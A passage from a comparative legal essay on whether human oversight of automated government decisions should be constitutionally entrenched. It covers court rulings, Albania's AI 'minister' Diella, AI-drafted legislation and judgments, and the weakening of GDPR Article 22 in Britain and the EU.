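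The judges found the law's safeguards sufficient and concluded that the legislature had kept the systems permanently under human control. The software may not use facial recognition or connect to other databases. A prefect, the state's representative in each area, must give reasons for authorising it, for at most a month at a time. The software may only draw attention to an event, and its output cannot by itself be the basis for an individual decision or a prosecution. The judges also went beyond the text by reading "may" as "must" in the provision that a prefect "may" end an authorisation whose conditions no longer hold.

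The statute, however, already provided for all the human control that the decision describes. The judges counted this control as one of several reasons why the law respected privacy. They did not say that a law without it would violate privacy, though a lawyer would certainly cite the decision to argue that it would.

The judges required an evaluation before parliament made the experiment permanent, and said that its constitutionality could then be examined again. The experiment was due to end in March 2025. The Sénat, the upper house of parliament, found the results too limited and patchy to justify either keeping or abandoning the cameras' software. Parliament tried to extend the experiment through an amendment to a law on transport security. In April 2025 the Conseil struck out the extension because it had no connection with the original bill, as La Quadrature du Net (2025), a French digital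 rights group, recalls. A rule of legislative procedure therefore restricted the experiment more than the right to privacy had.

By mid-2026, the law set the experiment to end in 2027, and a new public order bill contained an article to extend it further. *Amendement N°CL318* (Vicot, Saulignac and colleagues, 2026), a Socialist amendment that a committee adopted in June, deleted the article. Another amendment, published by the Assemblée nationale, proposed restoring the article and running the experiment until the end of 2030. The experiment, which judges approved partly because it was short, could therefore last more than seven years.

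Austria has the oldest rule of this kind and perhaps the easiest to satisfy. Jančát traces it to Constitutional Court rulings of the 1980s. An authority legally responsible for a decision must have decisive influence over the computer process that produces it, so a purely automated decision is inadmissible unless a special law allows it. But Austrian courts accept a decision written by software if an authorised person approves sending it. Joan's clerk with the "confirm" button might well satisfy this requirement. Pollicino warns against this kind of formal reassurance.

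Michigan's experience suggests how little a token human role protects people. In October 2013 the state's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, a system that compared claimants' statements with employers' wage records, much as Joan's agency does. It could spread a worker's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks, so someone who had worked in January and claimed benefits in March appeared to have done both at the same time. The software sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used. If the claimant did not answer within about ten days, it recorded fraud. The agency then demanded repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and took the money from wages and tax refunds.

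The state later reviewed the fraud findings from those two years. MiDAS had made 40,195 of them alone, and 85 per cent were wrong; an earlier partial review had put the figure at 93 per cent. Officials had taken some part in another 22,589, and 44 per cent of those were still wrong. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the officials' involvement may not explain the whole difference in error rates.

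Grant Bauserman and other claimants sued the agency under the due process clause of Michigan's constitution, alleging that it had taken their money without proper notice or a chance to reply. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled four to three that people could seek damages from the state for such a violation, and that October the state agreed to pay 20 million dollars. The European rulings described here created no such liability. The risk of paying damages would matter to a finance ministry that wanted to spend less on officials. The justices did not, however, hold that a person must make fraud findings.

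Due process also does not always require a hearing before a benefit stops. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about a disability benefit, the US Supreme Court told judges to weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of error (and how far a further safeguard would reduce it), and the burden on the government. Eldridge lost because the agency had told him its reasons, invited a written reply and relied largely on medical records. In the United States, Joan would have no general right to a hearing before her payments stopped, but she could object that a letter reading "change in circumstances", with no mention of a warehouse, gave her nothing to reply to.

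### Systems that rewrite their own rules

One paragraph of the French decision of 2018 comes closest to a constitutional ban on a type of AI. It requires an agency to master the algorithm and its changes well enough to explain to a person, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm handled their case. The judges concluded that an agency therefore cannot base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise the rules it applies without the agency's control and validation.

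The ban does not cover systems that only advise an official, and it permits a learning system if the agency checks and approves each change. Its constitutional rank is uncertain because the judges deduced it from the duty to master the algorithm, which was in the statute they were reviewing, before concluding that the safeguards as a whole were adequate. If a later parliament deleted that duty, judges would have to decide whether Article 16 of the Declaration requires it anyway. They have not ruled on this, but they very likely would hold that Article 16 requires something similar.

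The CJEU took a similar route in the passenger case. The directive refers to "pre-determined" criteria, which the judges read as ruling out self-learning systems that can change the assessment process, the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. They linked this reading to the Charter, observing that such systems can be so opaque that nobody can tell why a program flagged a passenger, which may deprive the passenger of an effective remedy under Article 47. Because the Charter supported the court's reading, a legislature that left out the word "pre-determined" would not automatically avoid the ban.

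Germany's judges allowed the police to use self-learning systems only with special procedural safeguards. Hesse's police did not use such systems, but bidt's *artificial intelligence in court* explains that the law was worded broadly enough to permit them, and the judges set their standards on that assumption. They saw a particular danger in systems that develop their own patterns and move further and further from what people programmed, until officials can no longer follow the results and the state loses control of the tool. The safeguards must make up for this danger. A legislature can also lower the threshold for using data analysis if it excludes such systems from the start. The rules are therefore stricter for more intrusive methods, but the police and their critics can still dispute which safeguards are sufficient.

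### Current models under these rules

Large language models usually do not learn while in use, because developers fix their internal weights before release and change them only in a new version. A ban on systems that revise themselves therefore does not cover most of today's models, although they are far harder to understand than the learning systems that worried the judges in 2018.

Some uses of AI models would still violate the French requirement that an agency validate changes to the rules behind its decisions. If an agency rents a model and the supplier replaces it, those rules have changed without the agency's validation. The same could happen with an agent that keeps notes on past cases and consults them in new ones. If it noted that claimants with warehouse jobs usually turn out to be fraudsters, it would then be applying a criterion that no official had approved. A French agency would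 have to freeze the version it had tested and either switch off the notes or review them.

The duty to explain is a bigger obstacle. A language model can write Joan a fluent letter of reasons, but the letter is more output and need not describe how the model arrived at 0.91. French law requires the agency to explain how the processing was applied to her. Jančát similarly concludes that black-box systems are inadmissible for administrative decisions in Austria, because the authority owes reasons and cannot blame its computer for poor ones. The Houston ruling might be easier to satisfy. If the agency gave Joan the record that triggered the score and let her rerun the model without it, she could test the result without understanding the model.

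Finland's law bars language models, even frozen ones, from deciding cases alone, because people have to write the processing rules in advance and nobody writes a model's weights. It doesn't stop officials from using a model to draft those rules. A model could turn a benefits act into 300 if-then instructions, a lawyer in the agency could correct and adopt them, and ordinary software could apply them. Joan's letter could then state in one sentence the instruction that stopped her payment. The instruction might still be bad if the lawyer also thought that a name and a birthday were enough.

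The Slovak safeguards depend least on the technology. Audits before and after launch, logs, error statistics and the power to order a shutdown make sense for both a spreadsheet and a language model, and the judges said supervision must go deeper as systems grow more complex. EU legislation now adds further duties for police tools. Pfeffer (2026) argues in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts* that these tools already regularly count as high-risk under the AI Act, while the constitutional limits on them remain unsettled in many respects.

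American due process is the rule most sensitive to progress in AI, because *Mathews v. Eldridge* makes the risk of error part of the test. If a system was wrong 85 per cent of the time, a lawyer could easily show that human review justified the burden on the government. If a newer system made one mistake in a thousand decisions, the government would argue that having an official review every file would add delay and perhaps new errors. A claimant wronged by that one mistake could object, but under *Mathews* judges weigh the procedure for claimants in general, not for rare exceptions.

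## Public offices that only humans may hold

Under *Mathews*, the argument for assigning an official to Joan Pettifer's file weakens as the software makes fewer mistakes. A rule that reserves a public power to human beings applies whatever the error rate, because it determines who may exercise the power and does not protect an individual right. An act by anyone else is unlawful even if it is correct.

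### Who decides and who reviews

Constitutions have always had rules about who may use which power. Only a parliament can pass a statute, for example. In 1967, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court applied one of these rules strictly when it struck down tax offices' power to impose criminal penalties for tax offences. Article 92 of the Basic Law entrusts judicial power to judges, and the court held that criminal punishment is part of that power. A tax office therefore could not impose even a light penalty, and a taxpayer's right to challenge the penalty in court did not make it constitutional.

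A right to human review, such as the one the CJEU found in Article 22 GDPR, lets the software's decision stand unless Joan objects, an arrangement the German judges rejected. Reserving the decision to an official would protect her without requiring her to object, and it would protect a company equally well.

A rule that reserves an office for humans has two weaknesses. It gives no particular person a right, so it can be hard to find someone whom a court will allow to enforce it. A human officeholder may also satisfy it just by signing what a machine decided. Kayser-Bril's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* describes Victor Miller, who ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, in 2024 and promised to let a chatbot make his decisions. Miller claimed to have put AI on the ballot, but he was the candidate, and he received 327 of about 11,500 votes. If he had won, no rule on who may be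 mayor would have stopped him from doing whatever the chatbot suggested.

### Albania's virtual minister

Diella began as a chatbot on the Albanian government's online services portal. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that it would join his cabinet as the world's first AI minister and take charge of public tenders, which he promised to make free of corruption.

The legal documents were worded more cautiously. Decree 331 of 12 September appointed Rama as prime minister, and its Article 2 made him responsible for "the establishment and functioning" of an AI ministry called Diella, according to Euronews Albania's *President Begaj Decrees 16 Ministers of the Rama 4 Government*. Decree 333 of 15 September covered the rest of the cabinet. On the Albanian Government's list of decreed members, sixteen people have portfolios, and the virtual ministry appears only as an additional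 responsibility for Rama.

Appointing a program as a minister would have run into Article 103 of Albania's constitution, under which anyone who can be elected to parliament can become a minister. Article 45 gives the right to be elected to citizens aged 18 or over. Semini (2025) reported in *Albania’s AI-generated minister addresses parliament* that on 18 September the government showed parliament a video in which a synthetic voice argued that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood". But Article 45 does mention citizens, and no Albanian law makes a program a citizen. In Euronews Albania's *How Will the Appointment of the ‘Virtual Minister’ Be Carried Out?*, the President's office explained that Article 2 of the decree gave a function to the prime minister, who met the constitutional conditions.

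Thirty-nine deputies of the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to annul Article 2 and the matching sentence in the second decree. They argued that the President had created a new ministerial structure and given Rama a responsibility that neither the constitution nor any statute provided for. According to Startmag's *Why Diella, the virtual minister of Albania created with AI, ended up*, the opposition objected to giving public tasks to a mechanism that cannot take responsibility for its choices, not to the technology itself.

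The Court considered the case on the documents on 26 May 2026 and decided it on 8 October. Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) reproduces the Court's statement, which begins with the principle that using AI cannot change the constitutional order of public powers, responsibility and accountability, and that a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace those powers. The Court derived this from the rule of law and the principle of legality, so it should apply to every public body in Albania, including local ones.

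The judges then found that they had no power to test the two decrees against this principle. Albania's constitution lets the Court review public bodies' normative acts, meaning those that lay down general rules, but the judges held that these provisions affected only Rama as an individual. The Court may also settle disputes over powers between branches of the state. It accepted that such a dispute can exist even when the bodies concerned deny it, but found that the 39 deputies were neither a party to one nor directly affected. The Court can also check whether ministers are eligible and properly appointed, but the judges found no office-holder to check, whatever term the decrees used.

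The full reasoning followed on 9 November. Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the virtual minister, Diella, is a program that has no legal capacity and cannot act independently, so the rules on eligibility and incompatible posts do not apply to it. The majority also held that the "ministry" is not a ministry, because it has no organisation, assets or legal responsibility of its own. They regarded Diella as a tool for processing data in public tenders. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have annulled the provisions as unconstitutional.

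### A tool that nobody can review

Each step of the majority's reasoning is plausible, but the result is odd. If the President had appointed a sixteen-year-old as minister, the Court could presumably have annulled the appointment, because the appointee would have been a person who failed the test in Article 103. A program fails that test far more completely, and for that reason the Court did not apply it. The rule that only humans may be ministers remains, but a government can avoid this kind of challenge by giving the title to software without calling it an appointment.

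The ruling on disputes between branches widens the gap. Parliament probably has the best claim to complain that someone bypassed the normal way of creating a ministry, but Rama's Socialists have a secure majority there and did not want to bring the case, though they perhaps could have. The deputies who wanted to bring it could not.

In the Court's defence, the decrees gave Diella a title but no powers, so annulling them would have changed little in practice. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) found no evidence in October 2025 that the software decided anything, and quoted an IT specialist, Besmir Semanaj, who called it "just a chatbot".

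Calling Diella a tool may also cause the government trouble later. If a tool cannot hold public power, it cannot award a contract. A company that lost a tender after Diella assessed the bids could ask an administrative court which official made the award, and the agency would have to name one.

The company's case would then depend on what the named official had done, and the Court has given no test for that. A procurement officer who signs every ranking the software produces formally preserves the division of powers. The Court's statement does not distinguish this nominal oversight from a real decision. The principle would be much stronger if the Court had added that an official must be able to give reasons for the award other than the software's result.

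Diella's role in tenders is still unclear. The Albanian Government's website describes two tasks: preventing officials from tailoring the terms of reference to a favoured company, and making bidders' documents public. As an example of tailoring, it cites a tunnel construction tender from before 2013 that required experience in musical systems. In the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, an undated government announcement, the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, said that the aim was to bring AI into procurement by the autumn of the following year. But JavaNews' *Më pak burokraci* (2026) reports that on 17 November 2026, eight days after the Court published its reasoning, the government released a video in which the avatar presented a new system of centralised purchasing. According to the headline of Abc News' *Revolucion digjital në prokurimet publike*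 (2026), Rama said that everything goes through Diella. If he meant this literally, a losing bidder may soon ask an administrative court the question that the deputies could not get answered.

According to Kayser-Bril, a corrupt official might welcome such a system because rigging a tender normally requires risky collusion, whereas someone who alters the code or training data of a system that outsiders cannot audit may leave no trace. Nobody has shown that this happened with Diella. However, Startmag, citing the Austrian newspaper *Der Standard*, reports that the director general of AKSHI, the state agency that built Diella, and her deputy were under house arrest in an investigation into rigged tenders. AKSHI also ran the public consultation on Albania's AI bill from 29 May to 26 June 2026, according to its own notice (AKSHI 2026). The draft, the Council of Ministers' *Projektligj për inteligjencën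 artificiale*, aims to align fully with the EU's AI Act, so it should include the Act's duty of human oversight. However, it would be an ordinary statute, which Rama's majority could pass and later change.

### California and laws written by software

Members of parliament may come to depend on software as much as ministers do. Rama announced in October 2025 that each of his party's 83 deputies would get an AI assistant, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania Makes History with AI Cabinet Member* (2025). Maggy Krell, a Democrat in the California State Assembly, says AI "is not the 4th branch of government". NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026) reported that she planned to introduce a state constitutional amendment on 7 December to prohibit AI from replacing human decision-making in lawmaking.

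The amendment would go into Article IV of the state constitution, which governs the legislature. It needs a two-thirds vote in each house (54 of 80 in the Assembly and 27 of 40 in the Senate) and then voter approval. Krell told NPR that she preferred a constitutional amendment over a bill because voters would have to approve it. Legislators could still use AI for research and to compare or summarise laws, but a law would be invalid if AI had replaced human decision-making in its creation.

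Krell did not explain how anyone would establish this. Legislators have already used AI to draft bills. In 2023 Clyde Vanel, a member of the New York Assembly, used a model to research and draft a bill on tenants' access to their rental agreements. The same year Ro Khanna, a member of Congress from California, used ChatGPT for parts of a federal bill, and in 2024 Alexander Kolodin used it for part of an Arizona bill on political deepfakes. All three disclosed this, but a lawsuit under Krell's clause would more likely concern someone who had not disclosed it.

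A judge would have to know which decision counts before gathering any evidence. If only the vote counts, the clause would change nothing, because AI has never replaced a human in passing a Californian law and cannot do so while elected members vote. If choosing what a bill contains also counts, a law could be invalid because software wrote the whole text and members passed it unread. But members also pass unread bills that lobbyists wrote, as the legal experts in NPR's report point out. Krell's wording would not affect those laws, since lobbyists are human. That distinction is defensible, because voters can identify and oppose a lobbyist's client, but it has little to do with how carefully the elected members thought.

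Proving the broader kind of replacement would be difficult. The text of a law is poor evidence, since programs meant to detect AI writing rely on style, and a few edits can mislead them. Records of what a member's office asked a chatbot would be much better evidence, but the office or its software supplier holds them. California's judges also normally refuse to examine legislators' thinking when they review a law. The amendment could lift that restriction because it too would have constitutional rank, but it would have to do so clearly.

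Errors in official documents sometimes reveal that they were prepared with AI. In October 2025 two US federal judges admitted that their staff had used AI to prepare orders that the judges had withdrawn because of errors. Better models make fewer such errors, so such evidence will become scarcer as legislators rely more on these models.

Article IV already contains a rule that courts can apply without determining what legislators were thinking. Since 2016, a bill has had to be online in its final form for 72 hours before the vote to become law, and courts can check this from the publication time. Krell could require something equally easy to check, such as a public statement of which passages software drafted, or a hearing at which the bill's sponsor answers questions about it without assistance. Neither would prove that a member had exercised judgement, but the hearing would embarrass a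 member who had not.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told NPR that a rule against using AI needs to be precise about what it forbids and to whom. He also sees a danger that legislators who depend on AI will never learn to write laws. Cary Coglianese of the University of Pennsylvania worries that they will stop thinking problems through, but adds that AI might reduce mistakes and human prejudice in legislation. Both fears concern habits that develop over years, so a judge who examines one law at a time would have trouble detecting them.

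### Judges

It is easier to prove that a human made a decision in courts, where judges must publish their reasons. In January 2023 Juan Manuel Padilla, a judge in the Colombian city of Cartagena, ruled that an autistic child should not have to pay fees for his treatment. He copied his questions to ChatGPT and its answers into the judgment. In judgment T-323 of 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court found that Padilla had based his decision on the law and earlier cases before he consulted ChatGPT, so the program had not replaced him and he had not violated due process. The Court held that AI must not replace a judge's own reasoning, that judges who use it must disclose this and check the results, and that the judiciary's governing council must issue guidelines.

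The Colombian judges could apply their test because Padilla had disclosed everything, including the questions he asked ChatGPT. Their finding also rests on his having written his legal reasons before he asked them. A judge who asked ChatGPT first and wrote the reasons afterwards could produce much the same judgment, particularly now that a model can draft the reasons too. The ban on replacement therefore depends on the duty of disclosure, which a judge who wanted to break the ban would be unlikely to obey.

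In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a prison sentence although the sentencing judge had seen a risk score whose supplier kept its method secret. The court held that the score could inform the sentence but not determine it, and found that the judge had given other reasons for the sentence.

*The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Constitutional Adjudication* compares the EU, Estonia, the United States and four Arab states, and finds that courts use AI for support tasks such as research and sorting cases. It argues that interpreting a constitution must remain a task for human judges alone, and gives two reasons without clearly separating them. The first is that statistical models cannot weigh competing principles. This argument was stronger a few years ago, and a rule based on it alone would lose its justification if models became good at such weighing. The second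 is that a constitutional court's authority depends on judges who justify their conclusions in public. This reason would hold however good the software became, because it concerns who answers for the judgment.

Article 92 of the German Basic Law fits the second reason. It entrusts judicial power to "the judges", and German lawyers generally take this to mean human beings, although the drafters of 1949 had no reason to consider anything else. The judgment on tax penalties suggests that a statute allowing software to convict people of minor offences would fail even if every defendant could then ask for a judge. That ruling gives no guidance on how much of a draft judgment a program may write.

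Italy has a more detailed rule, but only in an ordinary statute. Article 15 of Law 132 of 2025 reserves to the judge every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and adopting measures. A judge who let a program decide which of two witnesses was more credible would therefore break the law, even if he chose the sentence himself. The article does not specify what then happens to the judgment. A later parliament could shorten the list by a simple majority, though Article 102 of the constitution, which gives the judicial function to ordinary judges, would still limit how much of that function parliament could hand to software.

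### Officials

Law 132 is less strict with the rest of the state. Article 14 lets public bodies use AI to support their decisions and makes a person solely responsible for the result. This would give Joan someone to hold responsible, which her letter about a "change in circumstances" did not. But the article does not list the judgements that the official must make personally, so the person responsible could be the clerk who confirms 400 files a day.

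Article 33(4) of Germany's Basic Law requires the state, as a rule, to entrust the regular exercise of sovereign authority to public servants who owe it a special duty of loyalty, chiefly career civil servants. The drafters wanted reliable officials, and disputes over the rule have mostly concerned private staff. In 2012 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled on a complaint from an offender in a psychiatric hospital in Hesse, whom employees of a privately organised company had locked in his room. The court accepted the arrangement, partly because public bodies still owned and controlled the company, but held that every exception to Article 33(4) needs a justification and that saving public money is not enough by itself.

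That judgment helps define the phrase "as a rule", which also appeared in Zurich's rejected clause on human decisions. It shows that judges can enforce limits on exceptions even when the text does not define them. It also shows that a person directly affected by a decision can sometimes enforce a rule about who holds power, unlike the Albanian deputies, whom the decrees had not directly affected.

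Joan could try the same argument in Germany if her agency replaced its officials with software to cut its wage bill, but she would face two difficulties. First, lawyers disagree about whether paying and stopping benefits counts as sovereign authority, a term that certainly covers police work. Second, German law attributes an automated decision to the agency that runs the software, so the agency could reply, much as the Albanian majority did, that its officials still hold the power and the program is only their instrument. A court would then have to decide whether Article 33(4) is satisfied when officials hold a power they no longer use.

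## The argument for entrenchment, and whether statutes erode

The case for entrenching human oversight also starts with the wish to save public money, which Germany's judges did not accept as reason enough to take sovereign tasks from public servants. An agency that replaces 200 clerks with software can show the saving in this year's budget. The losses fall on claimants like Joan Pettifer, who are few and scattered, and many of the losses surface only months later, in appeals and rent arrears. Supporters of entrenchment conclude that the majority that writes the budget should not also be able to abolish the clerk's role.

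### Four premises

Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Oversight that rests on ordinary law erodes when automation becomes cheap and attractive.
2. Constitutional rules hold under the same pressure, and they change what agencies do.
3. Human oversight stays worth having as AI improves.
4. The costs of a rigid rule are smaller than the gains.

The conclusion that a state should entrench human oversight depends on all four premises. If ordinary statutes hold up well, there is little need for entrenchment. If agencies ignore the constitution, a clause in it doesn't help Joan. If software came to judge claims so well that officials only added mistakes, an entrenched clause would stop parliament from responding by removing the clerk. And a rule can work as intended and still do too much harm, for instance by delaying every first payment.

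The reasoning comes from the theory of precommitment, which the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster developed in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens sing but knows that their song will make him steer onto the rocks, so he orders his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore him if he begs for release. Elster regards this as a rational way to deal with a weakness one can foresee. It works only because something outside Ulysses holds him, since he would break a promise to himself once he heard the song. In the constitutional version, a parliament foresees that a budget crisis will tempt it to drop human oversight, and it relies on a supermajority rule and the courts to hold it back. An ordinary statute doesn't bind parliament in this way because a simple majority can repeal it.

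Stephen Holmes, an American political theorist, defended constitutions along these lines in his 1988 essay *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*. He stressed that fixed rules also enable people to act, as grammar enables them to speak. On that view, a ministry that no longer had to fight over the clerk's job in every budget round could spend that time improving the software. Elster later grew more doubtful, pointing out in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) that people who write constitutions mostly bind others. This is the starting point of the democratic objection to entrenchment.

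The Ulysses analogy fits oversight only if later parliaments weaken the rules because they are tempted, not because they are better informed. Ulysses knows that the Sirens are dangerous, but nobody writing a clause in 2026 knows much about the software of 2040. The first premise, that oversight rules weaken, can be checked without settling whether they should.

### Erosion without a change in the law

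An agency can drop human checks without any change to the statute. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites Australia's Robodebt scheme as a documented case of automated decisions that did harm at scale without adequate legal control. The welfare department had long compared claimants' reported earnings with tax records. Officers treated a mismatch as a lead and could ask the employer for payslips. From 2016, the department's software instead averaged yearly income across fortnights, much as Michigan's MiDAS did with quarterly earnings. It demanded repayment where the average disagreed with the claimant's reports, unless the claimant could find the old payslips.

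Robodebt fits the mechanism in the first premise better than any change in the law does, because the government expected to save more than a billion Australian dollars. But Parliament had not authorised averaging, and government lawyers had warned in 2014 that it would need new legislation. Robodebt therefore supports entrenchment less than it might seem to, since a department that was already breaking an ordinary statute might have broken a constitutional clause too, at least until someone took it to court.

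### Article 22 in Britain

The best evidence on whether the law itself erodes comes from comparing the EU's GDPR with the UK's version. When Britain left the EU's legal order at the end of 2020, it kept a nearly word-for-word copy of the GDPR, including Article 22. From then on, Parliament could change the copy by simple majority, while changing the original still required the EU's legislative procedure.

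In 2021 a government taskforce recommended scrapping Article 22. Ministers consulted on the idea and decided against it, but put a looser version of the article into a bill that lapsed with the 2024 election. The new Labour government brought back much the same rewrite, which became law in June 2025 as part of the Data (Use and Access) Act and has been in force since February 2026.

The Act replaces Article 22 with four articles. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone judging this must consider how far profiling produced the result. Article 22B keeps a prohibition mainly for significant decisions based wholly or partly on specially protected data, such as health data. Those are still allowed with explicit consent, or for reasons of substantial public interest where a contract requires the decision or a law requires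 or authorises it. All other significant decisions may be fully automated, subject to ordinary data protection rules. Article 22C requires the organisation to tell people about such decisions and to let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

Article 22D lets a minister declare, in regulations that both Houses must approve, that certain kinds of decision do or do not have meaningful human involvement. A minister could declare that a clerk who confirms 400 files a day is meaningfully involved, though a court might find that this exceeded the minister's power. Because changing the definition takes no new Act, this protection is even easier to weaken than one that only a new Act could change.

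This significantly loosens the rules for private companies. A lender that once had to show that automation was necessary for the contract, or get the customer's explicit consent, can now automate first and offer human intervention afterwards. The effect on Joan's benefit is much smaller. Article 22 already let a statute authorise automated decisions, and Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make benefit decisions if an official is responsible for its operation. The same Act abolished the independent adjudication officers who had decided claims. So the erosion that matters most to British claimants happened in 1998, by simple majority, long before AI was cheap. The 2025 Act also gives claimants some protection by moving the test of meaningful involvement from regulators' guidance into the statute.

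### Article 22 in the EU

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify much of the EU's digital legislation that would also have rewritten Article 22. The present article opens with the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision and then lists three exceptions. The Commission's version opened instead with a permission, under which a decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only where one of the same three conditions applies.

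EDRi (2026), a European network of digital rights groups, described this as a shift from a prohibition with limited exceptions to a permission with conditions. The two forms logically allow and forbid the same decisions, but judges would read them differently. Courts usually interpret exceptions to a right narrowly, and in SCHUFA the CJEU treated the article as a prohibition in principle. A defendant's lawyer could argue that the new wording had removed that principle.

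The Commission's second change was substantive. It would let an automated decision count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. A lender that received forty applications a day, few enough for one employee to read easily, would no longer have to explain why it needed software to decide them. EDRi feared that automation would become the default in hiring, credit and access to services. But the proposal kept the conditions on the exception for decisions authorised by law, which is the exception benefits agencies rely on. As in Britain, the proposal mainly concerned companies.

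Negotiations among the member states then went back and forth. The first attempt at a common version was the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft*, the text deleted the change to Article 22 and recital 38, the passage of the preamble that explained it. In March, EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) called the deletions a step in the right direction but still urged legislators to reject the whole package.

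The change returned within weeks in a weaker form. In the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note of 17 April, the Presidency (the government chairing the talks) explained that several delegations had asked for a compromise that kept the structure of a prohibition with limited exemptions. The easier test for contracts moved to recital 38, under which a decision can be necessary even if software is not the only way to take it. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft of 21 May, again begins the article with the right not to be subject to automated decisions, and keeps human intervention as a minimum safeguard for decisions based on contract or consent.

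Recitals are not binding on their own, but judges use them to interpret the articles. In SCHUFA, the CJEU relied on the GDPR's preamble when it required human intervention for decisions authorised by law, which strengthened the article. A new recital could lead judges to weaken it.

On 21 October 2026 the governments agreed on their negotiating position. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced it as a simplification of the rules. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. The European Parliament is expected to settle its own position in February 2027, and only then can the two institutions start negotiating a final text. As of December 2026, Article 22 therefore still applies in the EU in its original wording.

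The rules around the article have come under pressure too. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that the Council kept the GDPR's definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow. But the Council's position also includes an article on AI that the Presidency had proposed dropping in April. noyb, the Austrian privacy group founded by Max Schrems, says in its statement *AI* that this article would make almost any use of personal data lawful "in the context of AI". Rudl describes it more narrowly, as allowing companies to train AI on personal data where they have a legitimate interest, with a right to object. If noyb is right, Joan could keep her protection against automated decisions but lose much of her control over the data used to make them.

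### How much the comparison proves

Britain replaced the article and the EU has not, as the first premise predicts. But the gap is narrower than it looks. Britain took almost four years from its first proposal to the Act, and the EU has been debating for only one. After Brexit, British ministers had a political reason to depart from EU law that no other government shared. Parliament was not entirely free, however, because companies in the EU can send personal data to Britain without extra safeguards only while the Commission considers British protection essentially equivalent. The Commission renewed that finding in December 2025, after the Act had passed. Scrapping human intervention altogether would have put the finding at risk.

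The October vote suggests that the EU's resistance came mainly from delegations working on the draft before the vote. Blocking a Commission proposal in the Council takes at least four states with more than 35 per cent of the EU's population. Germany, Austria and Estonia have about 21 per cent, so they could not stop the Council's position. The German objections that Rudl reports were about cookie banners and the lack of an impact assessment. The unnamed delegations that wanted to keep the prohibition had already preserved most of it during drafting, under the EU's ordinary legislative procedure, because a presidency prefers to settle objections before a vote.

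### Rules weakened at the start

Brazil's data protection law of August 2018 gave people the right to have "a natural person" review a solely automated decision. That December, President Michel Temer removed those words by provisional measure, a decree that takes effect at once but lapses unless Congress approves it. Congress approved the measure in 2019 but restored human review and let the regulator adjust the duty to an organisation's size. President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the restored paragraph in July 2019, and Congress did not override the veto. He argued that the paragraph would make many companies' business models unworkable, especially those of start-ups, and hamper credit risk analysis.

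A claimant like Joan in Brazil can thus ask for a review, and the agency can run her file through the same software and send her the same score of 0.91. The motive was plainly cost. But a majority in Congress wanted the human reviewer and two presidents did not, which doesn't fit the premise that later majorities erode statutes. A constitutional amendment would have avoided the veto, since Brazil's president cannot veto one, but it needs three fifths of each house in two rounds of voting.

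The EU's AI Act is a milder example. Its duties for high-risk systems, including human oversight of software that judges eligibility for benefits, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI* (2026), a legal news report from March, describes a Commission plan to delay them by up to 16 months, until the Commission confirms that the necessary standards are ready. According to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*, the text that member states' ambassadors confirmed on 13 May sets fixed dates instead. Systems in listed fields such as benefits have until 2 December 2027, and AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as machinery, has until 2 August 2028.

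The reason given was that standards, guidance and national authorities were late, a practical difficulty that is little evidence of whether legislators still want oversight. The duty itself remains. If Joan's agency already runs its software, the delay may matter little to her, since the original Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring older systems into line. The same text may do more lasting harm by no longer requiring organisations to ensure that their staff understand AI sufficiently, only to take measures to support this. This matters because a clerk who has never learned how a payroll match can go wrong is unlikely to question one.

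In the United States the rules were only executive guidance. In March 2024, under President Biden, the Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-24-10, which set minimum practices for federal agencies whose AI affected people's rights or safety. Agencies had to comply by 1 December 2024 or obtain an extension or waiver. They had to train operators, provide human oversight and offer human review of appeals. They also had to tell people when AI had harmed them, for instance by denying a benefit, and let people choose a human instead of AI where practicable.

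The Trump administration replaced the memorandum on 3 April 2025 with M-25-21, which aims to speed up the use of AI. For AI it defines as high-impact, the new memorandum keeps the requirements for human oversight, trained operators, and human review with a chance to appeal. It drops the opt-out, the general duty to notify people, and several requirements on discrimination. If a federal agency stopped Joan's benefit, she would still be entitled to ask for a human review, but she might not learn that software was involved in the decision.

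All three rules came under pressure when organisations first faced the cost of complying. Brazil removed the words "natural person" from its review provision before the law took effect in September 2020. The AI Act's duties had not started, and the American practices had been due for only four months. The premise predicts a different pattern, in which established safeguards slowly give way as software becomes cheaper. To protect these rules, a constitutional clause would have had to be in place before anyone knew whether they worked.

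### Rules that grew stricter

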